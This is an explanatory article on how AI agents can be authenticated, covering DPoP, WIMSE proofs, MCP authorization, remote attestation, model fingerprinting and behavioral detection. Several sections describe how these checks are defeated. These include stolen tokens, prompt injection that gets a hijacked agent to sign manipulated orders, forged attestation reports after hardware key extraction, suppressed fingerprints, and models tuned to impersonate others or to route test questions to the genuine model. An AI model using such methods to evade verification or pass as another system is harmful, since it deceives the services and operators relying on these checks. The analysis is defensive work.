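In mutual TLS, the sub-agent signs once per connection, and encryption protects the requests that follow. Large services often put a proxy in front of their servers that decrypts the traffic, so the sub-agent's connection ends at the proxy. The server behind it never receives the sub-agent's signature and has to rely on the proxy to identify the caller.

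### DPoP

In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify a method that puts the signature in the request itself. The sub-agent's software creates a key pair and signs a proof with the private key when it requests an access token. The issuer ties the token to the public key. The software then attaches a newly signed proof to every request that uses the token.

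WIMSE, an IETF project on identity for running software, has a similar design. *IETF's WIMSE Workload Credentials (2026)*, a draft, defines an identity token for use inside requests and a certificate for use in connections such as mutual TLS. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, describe the proof that must accompany the identity token. Most of the signed fields correspond to fields in DPoP:

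| What the signature covers | DPoP | WIMSE proof token |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | `htu`, the address without its query | `aud`, normally the address without its query |
| Method, such as fetching or submitting | `htm` | Left out |
| Time | `iat`, when the sender made the proof | `exp`, when the proof expires |
| A unique number for spotting repeats | `jti` | `jti` |
| The token sent with the proof | `ath`, a hash of the access token | `wth`, a hash of the identity token |
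| Other tokens in the request | Left out | `tth` and `oth`, hashes of those tokens |
| A value chosen by the server | `nonce`, if the server asks for it | Left out |
| Content of the order | Left out | Left out |

Suppose a thief copies the sub-agent's DPoP token and sends it to the supplier. The supplier refuses the request if it has no proof. If the thief signs a proof with a new key, the signature is valid, but the key isn't the one tied to the token. An old proof from the sub-agent is signed with the right key, but the supplier may reject it because its timestamp is outside the accepted window or its `jti` has already been recorded. A proof made for the stock database fails because its `htu` contains the wrong address.

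A client using OAuth has to send its token to the service it wants to use, so a dishonest service could try the token elsewhere. One defense is to name the intended service in the token, but Fett and colleagues call this "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments." With DPoP, the service can't use the token elsewhere because it doesn't have the client's private key.

A DPoP proof shows the supplier that the sender has the key tied to the token, but Fett and colleagues stress that it does not authenticate the client. A WIMSE identity token contains the name of the running software, so the supplier learns that "purchasing/sub-agent" is calling. Campbell and Schwenkschuster require a separate key for each such name and forbid using the key after the identity token expires.

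Neither proof covers the content of a request, so the same signature would be valid for an order of 400 seals or 4,000. TLS keeps outsiders from altering the order in transit, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic could change the quantity and forward the order with its proof still valid. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that their proof does not protect against an actively malicious intermediary.

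Temoshok and colleagues point to a related defense for people's browser sessions, an emerging specification called device bound session credentials. It lets Ana's browser prove that it holds a session key, so a thief who copied her session cookie would also need that key.

### Three attacks on Ana's sub-agent

How much these mechanisms help depends on what the attacker has taken. Suppose the sub-agent has an access token for the supplier that expires at 3 p.m., and an attacker attacks at 2:15.

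| What the attacker gets | Bearer token | Token tied to a key in a file | Token tied to a key in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can order until 3 p.m. | Cannot order | Cannot order |
| A copy of the token and any readable key | Can order until 3 p.m. | Can order until 3 p.m. | Cannot order, because nobody can copy the key |
| Control of the running sub-agent | Can order while in control, and until 3 p.m. with a copy | Can order while in control, and until 3 p.m. with copies | Can order while in control |

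In the mildest case, the attacker finds a token that a tool has printed to a log. Mutual TLS with a certificate-bound token, DPoP and WIMSE proofs all stop the attacker from using it, wherever the sub-agent keeps its key. If it is a bearer token, only its expiry time and the supplier's own limits restrict the attacker.

If an attacker finds a backup that contains both the token and the key file, they can sign fresh proofs on a laptop and pass every check at the supplier. Nothing is missing from Ana's company, so nobody there has reason to cancel the key. Short credential lifetimes help if the attacker can't obtain a replacement. SPIRE's helper, for example, won't renew a certificate for a process on the attacker's laptop. But if the backup also contains an OAuth refresh token and its key, the attacker can exchange that token for new access tokens. A hardware module prevents this attack because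 the backup can't contain the key.

In the worst case, the attacker runs code inside the sub-agent. The hardware module signs what that code sends it, and SPIRE renews the certificate because the process still has the registered properties. Fett and colleagues discuss the same situation in a browser, where malicious code can use the client's key without copying it. They think there is most likely no feasible defense at this level except keeping such code out. However, the attacker can use the key only from inside the sub-agent, and loses access when Ana's company shuts the process down.

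The attacker might try to get around that by preparing proofs in advance, dated for later that day, and taking them with the token. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable `nonce`. Even without a nonce, a DPoP proof for a request to the supplier contains the hash of a particular access token, so the attacker can't prepare proofs for tokens that don't exist yet.

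Prompt injection gives an attacker part of this control without any code. A signing key protects against it no better than a broker does. Even if the key is kept in hardware, the surrounding software signs a manipulated order just as it would a genuine one.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, talked to visitors on its customers' websites and held OAuth tokens that let it record sales leads in those customers' Salesforce databases. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker had used stolen copies of these tokens to export data from many customers' Salesforce systems between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

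The attacker searched the exported data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Customers often paste these into support requests. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all.

Multi-factor authentication for the customers' employees did not stop the thief from using the tokens, because they represented permission that someone had already given. The tokens also kept working for Drift while the thief used copies, so there was no disruption to alert the customers to the theft.

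Salesloft later said that the attacker had entered Drift's cloud environment and obtained the tokens there. Tying each token to a key would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens, but if Drift had kept the private keys in files next to them, the attacker could probably have taken both. If the keys had been in hardware, the attacker would have had to keep signing from inside Drift's environment, where Salesloft might have noticed and could have shut off access.

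### Signed requests to ordinary websites

Many websites that agents visit have never issued them a token. An online shop, for example, may still want to know whether an automated visitor comes from the company it names. Websites have traditionally relied on the visitor's network address and a line of text in the request that names the software. Anyone can copy the text, and the address can change or be shared by several programs.

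Web Bot Auth uses signatures instead. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted the design in 2025, and it now has an IETF working group. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent's software signs the name of the website it is visiting, along with the signature's creation and expiry times, and identifies the key it used. The website fetches the public key from the operator's domain and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests this way since 2025.

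Such a signature shows whose software is visiting, but not on whose behalf. If Ana and a stranger use the same company's browsing agent, the shop sees signatures from the same operator for both. The shop can use these signatures to let a known operator's agents through a bot filter, but to charge Ana's company for an order, it needs a login or a token that refers to her or her employer.

HTTP Message Signatures, the signature format used by Web Bot Auth, can also cover a hash of the request's content, which would let the recipient detect that a proxy had changed 400 seals to 4,000. *Workload Proof Token (WPT)*, a presentation to the IETF (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025), shows this format, proof tokens and mutual TLS as parts of WIMSE. A company can therefore choose between the simpler proof token and a signature that covers more of the request.

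### What MCP requires now

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which sets rules for connecting agents to tools, affects which of these protections agents get in practice. *Authorization* (2026), from the protocol's July 28 revision, makes authorization optional. For tools that run on the same machine and communicate through standard input and output, it recommends taking credentials from the environment, but credentials stored in environment variables are at risk of leaking.

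For tools reached over the web, a login under these rules goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software calls the tool's server without a token. The server refuses and points to the authorization server that issues its tokens.
2. The agent's software opens a browser window, where Ana logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server sends back a short-lived code through the browser.
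4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token, naming the tool server for which it wants the token.
5. The agent's software sends the token as a bearer token with every request.

MCP requires a tool server to reject tokens issued for any other server and forbids it to pass on the tokens it receives. A dishonest tool server run by the supplier therefore couldn't use the sub-agent's token at the company's stock database, provided the database follows the rule. But someone who copied the token from a log could use it at the supplier until it expired. Fett and colleagues found restricting tokens to one server cumbersome and recommend proof of possession, which MCP doesn't yet require.

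The July revision also addresses a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server tricks an agent into sending it a code that another server issued. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, agents are especially exposed because one client typically deals with many servers. The agent's software now records which authorization server it expects and checks it against the name in the response. The software still proceeds if a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, so the protection is incomplete until every authorization server supports the check.

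According to the March 2026 roadmap for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its maintainers had DPoP under review but were not actively working on it. By August they had made agent identity a priority. The November 16 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser, while callers are increasingly agents whose users aren't present. It also states that existing servers rely on "pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens." The maintainers plan to finalize MCP's specification for DPoP and give agents a standard way to use an identity of their own. They have moved the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, but the roadmap does not firmly commit to including DPoP in it.

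MCP also dropped sessions in July, which may make proofs harder to add. Any copy of a tool server can now handle any request, so the copies would need a shared list of the `jti` values they have already seen to recognize a repeated proof. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that such lists are difficult to synchronize, and that an attacker who can choose which copy receives a request may get a repeated proof accepted. If proofs expire within seconds or minutes, the attacker has less time to do this.

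WIMSE's proof tokens currently fit MCP even less well. In the March 2026 draft, Campbell and Schwenkschuster gave the proof its own header, a labeled line at the top of a web request, so a service could accept both bearer tokens and proofs while it switched over. In August, they moved the proof to the standard Authorization header, which holds only one credential, because a request that also relies on a bearer token is only as secure as that token. MCP requires its bearer token in the same header, so a request can't both follow MCP's authorization rules and carry a WIMSE proof in its current form. Those rules are optional, so a company could skip them and use WIMSE on its own servers, but it could use WIMSE with an outside supplier's servers only if the supplier did the same.

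*IETF's EPOP (2026)*, a July draft, instead puts the token and the proof that the sender holds the key into a single envelope. The envelope also works outside ordinary web requests, and the draft lists MCP among its intended uses. EPOP and the WIMSE proof token are both still drafts and could be changed or abandoned. DPoP is a standard, so an agent's developer can use it today with any service that supports it.

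## Inherence: recognizing an agent by what it is

If agents had an inherent trait like Ana's fingerprint, a thief who copied the sub-agent's token and key would still fail to log in, because the thief's software would not be the sub-agent.

Four properties make a fingerprint useful. It is distinctive, since practically nobody else has the same one. It is stable, so it still matches years after Ana enrolled. It is hard to transfer, although a good forgery can fool some sensors. And the sensor measures it live from a finger at login. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the biological basis of human identity has no counterpart in AI. The closest candidates are an agent's composition and its behavior.

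### Measuring what an agent is made of

Changing one character of a file changes its hash. Hashes of an agent's code, container (the code packaged with everything it needs to run), system prompt and model weights therefore describe the agent very precisely.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that uses such a description just before each run. The system compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the run if anything differs. The comparison runs inside a single process, without signatures, which is enough when one organization both runs the agent and decides whether to trust it. But Ana's supplier has to decide whether to trust an agent that her company runs. If the company only sent the supplier a list of hashes, it could send the approved ones while running something else.

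Remote attestation addresses this by having protected hardware take the measurement and sign it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes it as proof to a verifier who can't inspect the machine that a program is running as expected. Attestation covers more than an ordinary workload certificate. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model.

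Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation. Suppose Ana's sub-agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole operating system. With the supplier acting as verifier, the process could go like this:

1. Ana's company gives the supplier reference values, which are the hashes of the approved code, system prompt and weights.
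2. When the virtual machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before launching it. The chain begins with a component that is very hard to modify and ends with the sub-agent. No layer can change what the layer below recorded about it.
3. When the sub-agent contacts the supplier, the supplier's verifier sends a fresh random number.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues call the report evidence.
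5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its own policy, which might reject outdated firmware.
6. The verifier sends its result to the supplier's ordering system, the relying party, which decides whether to accept an order.

A matching report shows that the sub-agent is the approved version. Whoever examines that version beforehand must judge whether it deserves approval, because a hash of a model's weights cannot be used to determine how well the model follows instructions.

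Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a system of this kind, called Omega, on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics chips (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). Omega measures an agent's code, model, prompts and any adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model), and combines the results into one attested identity. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, because starting a separate one for each agent would be slow, at about 18 seconds each. It measures the fixed parts of the platform once and produces a short new report for the parts that change. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, explains that agents on Omega include this identity in their messages so other agents can check it before working with them.

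Measured composition compares unevenly with a fingerprint:

- **Distinctive.** Any two configurations have different hashes, but two copies of one configuration have the same hashes.
- **Stable.** The hashes stay the same until somebody changes a file. After that, they no longer match at all, so Ana's company has to send out new reference values each time it fixes a typo in the system prompt.
- **Hard to transfer.** Anyone who obtains the files can run them on similar hardware and get a genuine report with the approved measurements. Secrecy can prevent this for a proprietary model but not for one whose weights are public.
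- **Measured live.** The random number proves that the report is new, but the measurements in it may date from when the software was loaded.

The last weakness matters most for prompt injection. A hostile email reaches the sub-agent as ordinary input and changes none of the measured files, so the report is the same before and after the attack. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passes the check will behave according to its measurement, and they don't try to defend against its later compromise. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from the job it is authorized to do. This could expose a hijacked agent, but it does little to establish which agent it is.

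### Attacks on the attesting hardware

A verifier that accepts an attestation report relies on the signing key never having left the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract such keys. The attack used a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and these repetitions revealed enough to reconstruct secret keys. The device cost less than $1,000 in secondhand parts, compared with an estimate of around $170,000 that the paper cites from earlier work.

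Researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestations from one Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign reports for unprotected software running on any processor. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. On recent AMD processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported the work in October 2025, weeks after two other attacks were published.

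The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, so a stranger on the internet could not carry it out against a server in a guarded data center. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope and leave physical security to whoever operates the machine. But the company whose claim the supplier wants to check may own the server. A dishonest owner has the access the attack needs, and can use an extracted key to forge reports for as long as verifiers accept that key.

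Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some operators are adopting. A verifier can require evidence that the machine is in a trusted data center, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure locations. Both help, but they make the verifier depend on the data center's operator, which many users had adopted this hardware to avoid.

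Some attacks don't require physical access. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, researchers first defeated the integrity protection of AMD's confidential virtual machines through software alone in 2023. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Verifiers can refuse machines that lack the relevant updates, provided the report gives the processor's version accurately. For the supplier, then, a report from a large cloud provider's data center is fairly strong evidence of what is running, much stronger than the same report from a server in the other company's office.

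### Fingerprints planted in a model

Behavior can identify an agent without special hardware. The most deliberate method is to plant a fingerprint. A developer trains a model to give an odd answer to a secret question, and can later ask that question of any service suspected of running a stolen copy.

Ordinary changes to the model remove some fingerprints and leave others intact. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (additional training) on common datasets erased one earlier scheme entirely, and that deleting 5 or 10 percent of the characters in the secret questions weakened several others. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its own fingerprints survived fine-tuning and also survived quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

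Fingerprints are much harder to verify when the host wants to hide them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes, assuming that the host knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions. Eight schemes failed on every fingerprint query, one on 94 percent and the last on 65 percent, while the models remained useful for normal work. In the simplest attack, the host blocks the model's most likely words at the start of each reply. If the planted answer is "Paris", the model can still say something sensible about France, but its reply no longer begins with "Paris", so a verifier looking for that exact beginning doesn't find the fingerprint.

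These schemes exist to prove who owns a model, and a thief has reason to suppress the evidence. An agent logging in needs to be recognized, so the main threat to authentication is replay rather than suppression. Anyone who observes the secret question and its answer can repeat the answer with any software. A planted fingerprint used for authentication is therefore a password stored in the model's weights and shared by every agent built on that model.

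### Testing which model is answering

Other tests look for statistical traits that nobody planted in the model. They are usually meant to catch a company that sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, that the answers come from the advertised model or that they don't. A test can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a substitution.

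*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for providers that substitute another model in only a tenth of requests. The test sends 200 prompts and runs the advertised model locally to calculate how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, especially for temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. The test therefore finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. It flags the provider if the count exceeds a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

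Mei and colleagues collected responses from 26 honest services running two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. In simulated audits built from these responses, the test wrongly flagged the worst-affected service 6.9 percent of the time and most of the others less than 1 percent of the time. To simulate cheating, they replaced some of the responses with ones from other models. When they replaced 10 percent, the test caught at least 69 percent of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and response length. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced an earlier test that did better than its competitors at the time. When Mei and colleagues adjusted that test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it caught none of the 10 percent substitutions.

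The new test had the most trouble detecting when a model had been replaced with its previous release. When an outside provider served the old release, the test detected it in 33 percent of cases with short responses and 69 percent with longer ones. When the old release came from the developer's own platform, the test detected none of the cases with longer responses. The test also flagged a provider that openly added its own system prompt to every request, in 79 percent of audits with short responses and 99 percent with longer ones. This is a bigger problem for recognizing agents, because nearly every agent has its own system prompt. The supplier would have to know the sub-agent's prompt and allow for it. The supplier would also need a copy of the model, which rules out testing agents built on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

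Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, treat the system prompt as part of what they want to recognize. They created 237 configurations from 25 open models by varying the system prompt, temperature and weight precision. They asked each one for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at randomness, and the way a model departs from it depends on its configuration. (Richardeau and colleagues cite research showing that people can be identified in a similar way.) They trained a classifier on about 300 sequences from each configuration.

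The classifier picked the right one of the 237 configurations 60 percent of the time with eight new sequences, 77 percent with 32, and 83 percent with 64. It rarely confused different models, but it often confused different system prompts on the same model. For two prompts that gave a model a conservative or a liberal persona, it was right only a little more than half the time. Accuracy also fell as temperature rose, from 98 percent at 0.4 to 72 percent at 1.0.

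These figures apply when the classifier has seen every configuration before. A supplier can't assume it has seen an impostor's configuration, so Richardeau and colleagues also held back a tenth of the configurations. The system flagged 41 percent of the samples from the held-back configurations as unfamiliar, and only 23 percent of all its flags were correct. They describe recognizing unfamiliar configurations as an open problem. They also assume that nobody is trying to fool the test, and compare the test to a license plate, which is useful even though criminals can forge one.

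Forging a model's statistical traits is also possible. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, fine-tuned small models to pass as larger ones. Their attacker knows how the test works and what kinds of questions it asks, but not the exact questions. They tried three published tests. LLMmap asks probing questions about the model's identity, LLM-idiosyncrasies judges the style of ordinary replies, and Model Equality Testing compares a set of replies statistically with genuine ones. For Google's Gemma 1.1, the tests accepted each model as the 7-billion-parameter version at these rates:

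| Test | Small model (2 billion parameters) | Small model tuned to imitate | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Model Equality Testing | 7% | 23% | 100% |

On LLMmap, the imitation passed slightly more often than the real model. It copied the larger model's style but not its ability, scoring 38 percent on a general-knowledge benchmark where the larger model scored 59. In two other model families, imitations passed LLMmap 76 and 80 percent of the time and Model Equality Testing 40 and 60 percent. Imitations of a larger model from a different developer passed LLMmap only 0 and 6 percent of the time, but passed LLM-idiosyncrasies at least 95 percent of the time. All of the models were small and fairly old, so the rates for current ones could be quite different.

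Zhang and colleagues also tried a cruder trick that needs no imitation. They trained a filter to recognize test questions, sent those to the genuine large model and let the small model answer everything else. This passed LLMmap between 35 and 70 percent of the time. Unlike a fingerprint sensor, which reads the finger in front of it, a test over the internet measures whatever is at the other end of the connection, so an impostor with an account for the right model can pass the questions along to it.

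### Recognizing agents by how they use a website

Many agents reach services through ordinary web pages, where they leave traces in how they type, scroll and click. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded 56 students and seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, on a purpose-built test website, with about 1,000 runs for each agent. The tasks were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum.

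The agents used the mouse and keyboard in distinctive ways. Their mouse pointers jumped straight to each target, while people's pointers moved across the page. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut uses a different key. An open-source agent called Skyvern entered most of a long text at once and then typed the last 20 characters one by one.

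A classifier that used 50 measurements of such behavior separated the seven agents and the students almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Adding technical characteristics of the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those characteristics were less useful on their own because three of the agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) extends the method to network traffic, including how an agent's software opens an encrypted connection, and records 30 runs per agent.

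These habits come from the software around the model, and a developer can change them in an afternoon. A user can change some of them through the prompt. Claude for Chrome normally filled in text fields all at once, but it entered individual keystrokes when the prompt told it to type. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents become more like people. Their classifier can only choose among the agents it was trained on.

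For now, the method works best for detecting agents that don't identify themselves. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Signed requests don't solve this, because signing is voluntary and several of these agents don't sign. A shop could use behavior to tell that an unsigned visitor is probably an agent, then ask it to log in.

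### When impostors are rare

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose the supplier has a behavioral test that catches 95 percent of impostors and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine sessions. This is a much better test than most of those above. If one session in 1,000 comes from an impostor, then in 100,000 sessions the supplier can expect these numbers:

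| | Impostor | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 4.5 percent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(impostor | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

If the supplier blocked every flagged session, it would turn away 21 genuine customers for each impostor it stopped. For half of the flagged sessions to be impostors, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one genuine session in 1,000 while still catching 95 percent of impostors.

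Genuine agents often fail the test for a lasting reason, so running it twice helps less than it would if the errors were independent. The provider with its own system prompt failed most of Mei and colleagues' audits, and running the audit again would mostly have given the same wrong result. If the errors were independent, about 90 impostors and 40 genuine sessions would fail both times, so more than two-thirds of the sessions that failed twice would be impostors.

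The share of real alarms also depends on which sessions the supplier tests. If it tests only sessions that already look suspicious, and one in ten of those is an impostor, then 84 percent of alarms are real. An alarm is a better reason to ask for a fresh signature, or to have a person confirm the order, than to refuse the customer.

### Which kind of agent, or which agent?

Suppose the supplier has a test that makes no errors and cannot be forged, and it establishes that the caller is version 4.2 of a certain purchasing agent, running on a certain model. If 40 of the supplier's customers use that product, any of them could pass as any other. Richardeau and colleagues call their method "instance-level" fingerprinting, but they use "instance" to mean a configuration, so a thousand running copies of one configuration would count as the same instance.

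Human biometrics don't have this problem, because even bodies with the same genes differ. Identical twins have different fingerprints, since the ridges also depend on small chance differences in growth before birth. Copying a file introduces no such differences, so the copy is exactly the same as the original.

One could look for differences that develop later. The 40 companies presumably have different system prompts, so a hash of the prompt would tell their agents apart. But people can often get a model to reveal its system prompt, and anyone who has the text can build an agent with the same hash. An agent's memory is more distinctive, since two copies start to differ as soon as they do different work. But a hash of the memory changes with every new note, so the supplier would need a new reference value after each session. Someone who copies the agent together with its memory also has an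 identical agent until one of the two records something new.

Hardware can distinguish the sub-agent from an exact copy running on another chip. A chip can contain a key that no other chip has, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the component at the bottom of an attestation chain often provides a trustworthy identity for the device. If the supplier has recorded which chip Ana's company uses, it can reject a copy running on any other chip.

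This identifies the chip, though, and the sub-agent can't take the chip's key when it moves to another machine. Omega runs many agents on the same processor, and they would all share its key. The supplier can identify the sub-agent more precisely if the sub-agent creates its own key pair inside the protected environment when it starts, and the hardware includes the public key in its signed report. The supplier then knows that this key belongs to a process with this composition. A copy started elsewhere creates a different key, so the supplier can tell the two apart for as long as they run.

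Whether this still counts as inherence depends partly on the definition. Unmitigated Risk's *Rethinking Authentication* classifies a private key held in a security chip as something the software has, and code hashes and trusted execution environments as something the software is. For the agent, the key is a possession borrowed from the chip, even though a key built in at the factory is arguably as much a part of the chip as a fingerprint is of a finger.

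The division also matches what each kind of evidence can establish. The hashes show which version is running, but they are the same for every copy. The key differs between copies and remains valid whatever software is allowed to use it. To tell Ana's sub-agent from another copy of the same product, a supplier therefore has to rely on a key and on a record, made at an earlier enrollment, of whose key it is.

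## Independence: when two proofs count as two factors

The supplier could require the sub-agent to provide an API key and an attestation report as well as a signature, so that a thief would need all three. The extra proofs help less if a thief who gets one often gets the others too.

SIBS API Market's *What is strong customer authentication?* quotes EU payment law's current definition, which requires at least two elements (the law's word for proofs) categorized as knowledge, possession and inherence. The elements must be independent, meaning that "the breach of one does not compromise the reliability of the others".

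### What a shared failure costs

Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance per year of stealing the sub-agent's API key and a 1 percent chance of stealing its signing key. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent. Now suppose that both keys are on one server, and that there is also a 0.5 percent chance of an attacker taking over the server and getting both at once. The chance becomes

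0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or 0.51 percent, about fifty times higher. (If the takeover is already part of each key's 1 percent, the result is 0.50 percent.) A thief who has one key now has the other about a third of the time, instead of one time in a hundred.

Stronger proofs on the same server barely change this figure:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets everything |
|---|---|
| Two keys on one server | 0.51% |
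| The same, with each key ten times harder to steal separately | 0.50% |
| A third proof on the same server, with its own 1% risk | 0.50% |
| A third proof somewhere else, with its own 1% risk | 0.005% |

The EU definition best fits cases where one compromised factor exposes another, such as when a stolen password opens the mailbox that receives a service's one-time codes. On the shared server, neither key reveals the other, but a separate event exposes both. Article 9 of the EU's current technical rules on payment authentication covers that case too. It requires payment companies to limit the damage if someone compromises a phone or other multi-purpose device used for authentication.

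### Three proofs on one server

The sub-agent may well keep its API key in an environment variable and its signing key in a hardware module, and get its attestation report from the processor, all on the same machine. An attacker who runs code inside the sub-agent can read the API key and use the module to sign, and the attestation report still matches. According to GitGuardian, the main threat to a person's login is impersonation, whereas an attacker who takes over a machine's running software can use every factor on it at once.

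The three proofs amount to roughly one against a takeover of the server, but they still help against smaller leaks. A tool that prints the environment variables to a log exposes only the API key, and a stolen backup doesn't contain the signing key. Leaks like these are common, so the extra proofs are worth having.

Prompt injection is worse because the manipulated order comes with all three proofs, so the attacker doesn't have to obtain any of them. For an agent that reads strangers' messages all day, the chance of a shared failure could be well above half a percent.

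### Putting the proofs in different places

Ana's company could separate the proofs in several ways, each of which protects against a different failure:

| Separation | What it protects against | When the proofs still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key in a hardware module | Copied files and backups | The attacker runs code inside the sub-agent |
| Credentials from two issuers | A mistake or break-in at one issuer | Both credentials end up on the same server |
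| Key accepted only from the company's network addresses | Use of a stolen key elsewhere | The attacker works from inside that network |
| Ana's approval on her own phone | Control of the server | Ana approves without checking |

ISO/IEC's *IT Security and Privacy* (2023), an amendment to an international standard on identity management, recommends that two authenticators of the same factor come from different issuers. This makes sense for a person with cards from two banks. For the sub-agent, using different issuers protects against an issuer that gives a certificate to the wrong process, but not against an attacker on the machine that receives both credentials.

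Moving the signing key to another machine adds little security if that machine signs whatever the sub-agent sends. It helps more if the second machine makes its own checks, such as whether the order is under $6,000 and goes to a known supplier, because an attacker then has to defeat those checks too.

Human approval separates the proofs the most. GitGuardian recommends a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), in which the agent pauses, a person approves the action over a separate channel, and the agent continues with a token tied to that approval. If Ana catches 95 percent of false requests, the 0.51 percent risk falls to about 0.03 percent, but if she has already approved forty requests that day and catches just 20 percent, it falls only to 0.41 percent. GitGuardian calls this consent fatigue and suggests setting rules in advance so that people approve only the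 exceptions.

Another agent could give the approval. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that builds digital identity software, would allow this if a human has authorized the second agent to exercise judgment. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same hostile email, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other. A different model that sees only the item, quantity and price would be a more independent check.

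### Do machines have multi-factor authentication?

Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk, thinks machines need multi-factor authentication (MFA) too and finds a machine counterpart for each factor. For a workload, "something you have" covers tokens, certificates and a key in a security chip. "Something you are" covers its code hashes and process name, and "something you know" covers its configuration, API keys and other shared secrets. Hurst rates keys and attestation as strong evidence, and shared secrets and process names as weaker.

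In Unmitigated Risk's *Why It's Time to Rethink Machine and Workload Identity*, Hurst says that attestation "acts as the MFA for machines and workloads" because it covers a workload's identity, its environment and whether the workload runs within secure boundaries. Hurst thinks machines are arguably easier to secure than people, and wants AI agents to pass attestation before they get access and to use credentials that expire after each task.

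In *There is No MFA for Machines*, Davé argues that multi-factor authentication doesn't work for software. Davé is the marketing chief of Aembit, which sells software for controlling workloads' access. Davé says that machines can't enter one-time codes or use biometrics, that giving every machine several credentials is hard to manage, and that each additional credential could also be stolen. Davé would instead verify a workload's identity before every connection, set policies on which workloads may communicate, eliminate hard-coded secrets and check that machines have their security patches.

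The point about one-time codes is weak because any program can calculate many of these codes from a stored secret and the current time, and browsing agents now fill in login forms. But a better argument supports Davé's conclusion. Ana's code comes from her phone, while a program would probably keep the secret for its codes next to its password. The program could complete a two-factor login, but a thief would need to break into only one place to get both the password and the secret.

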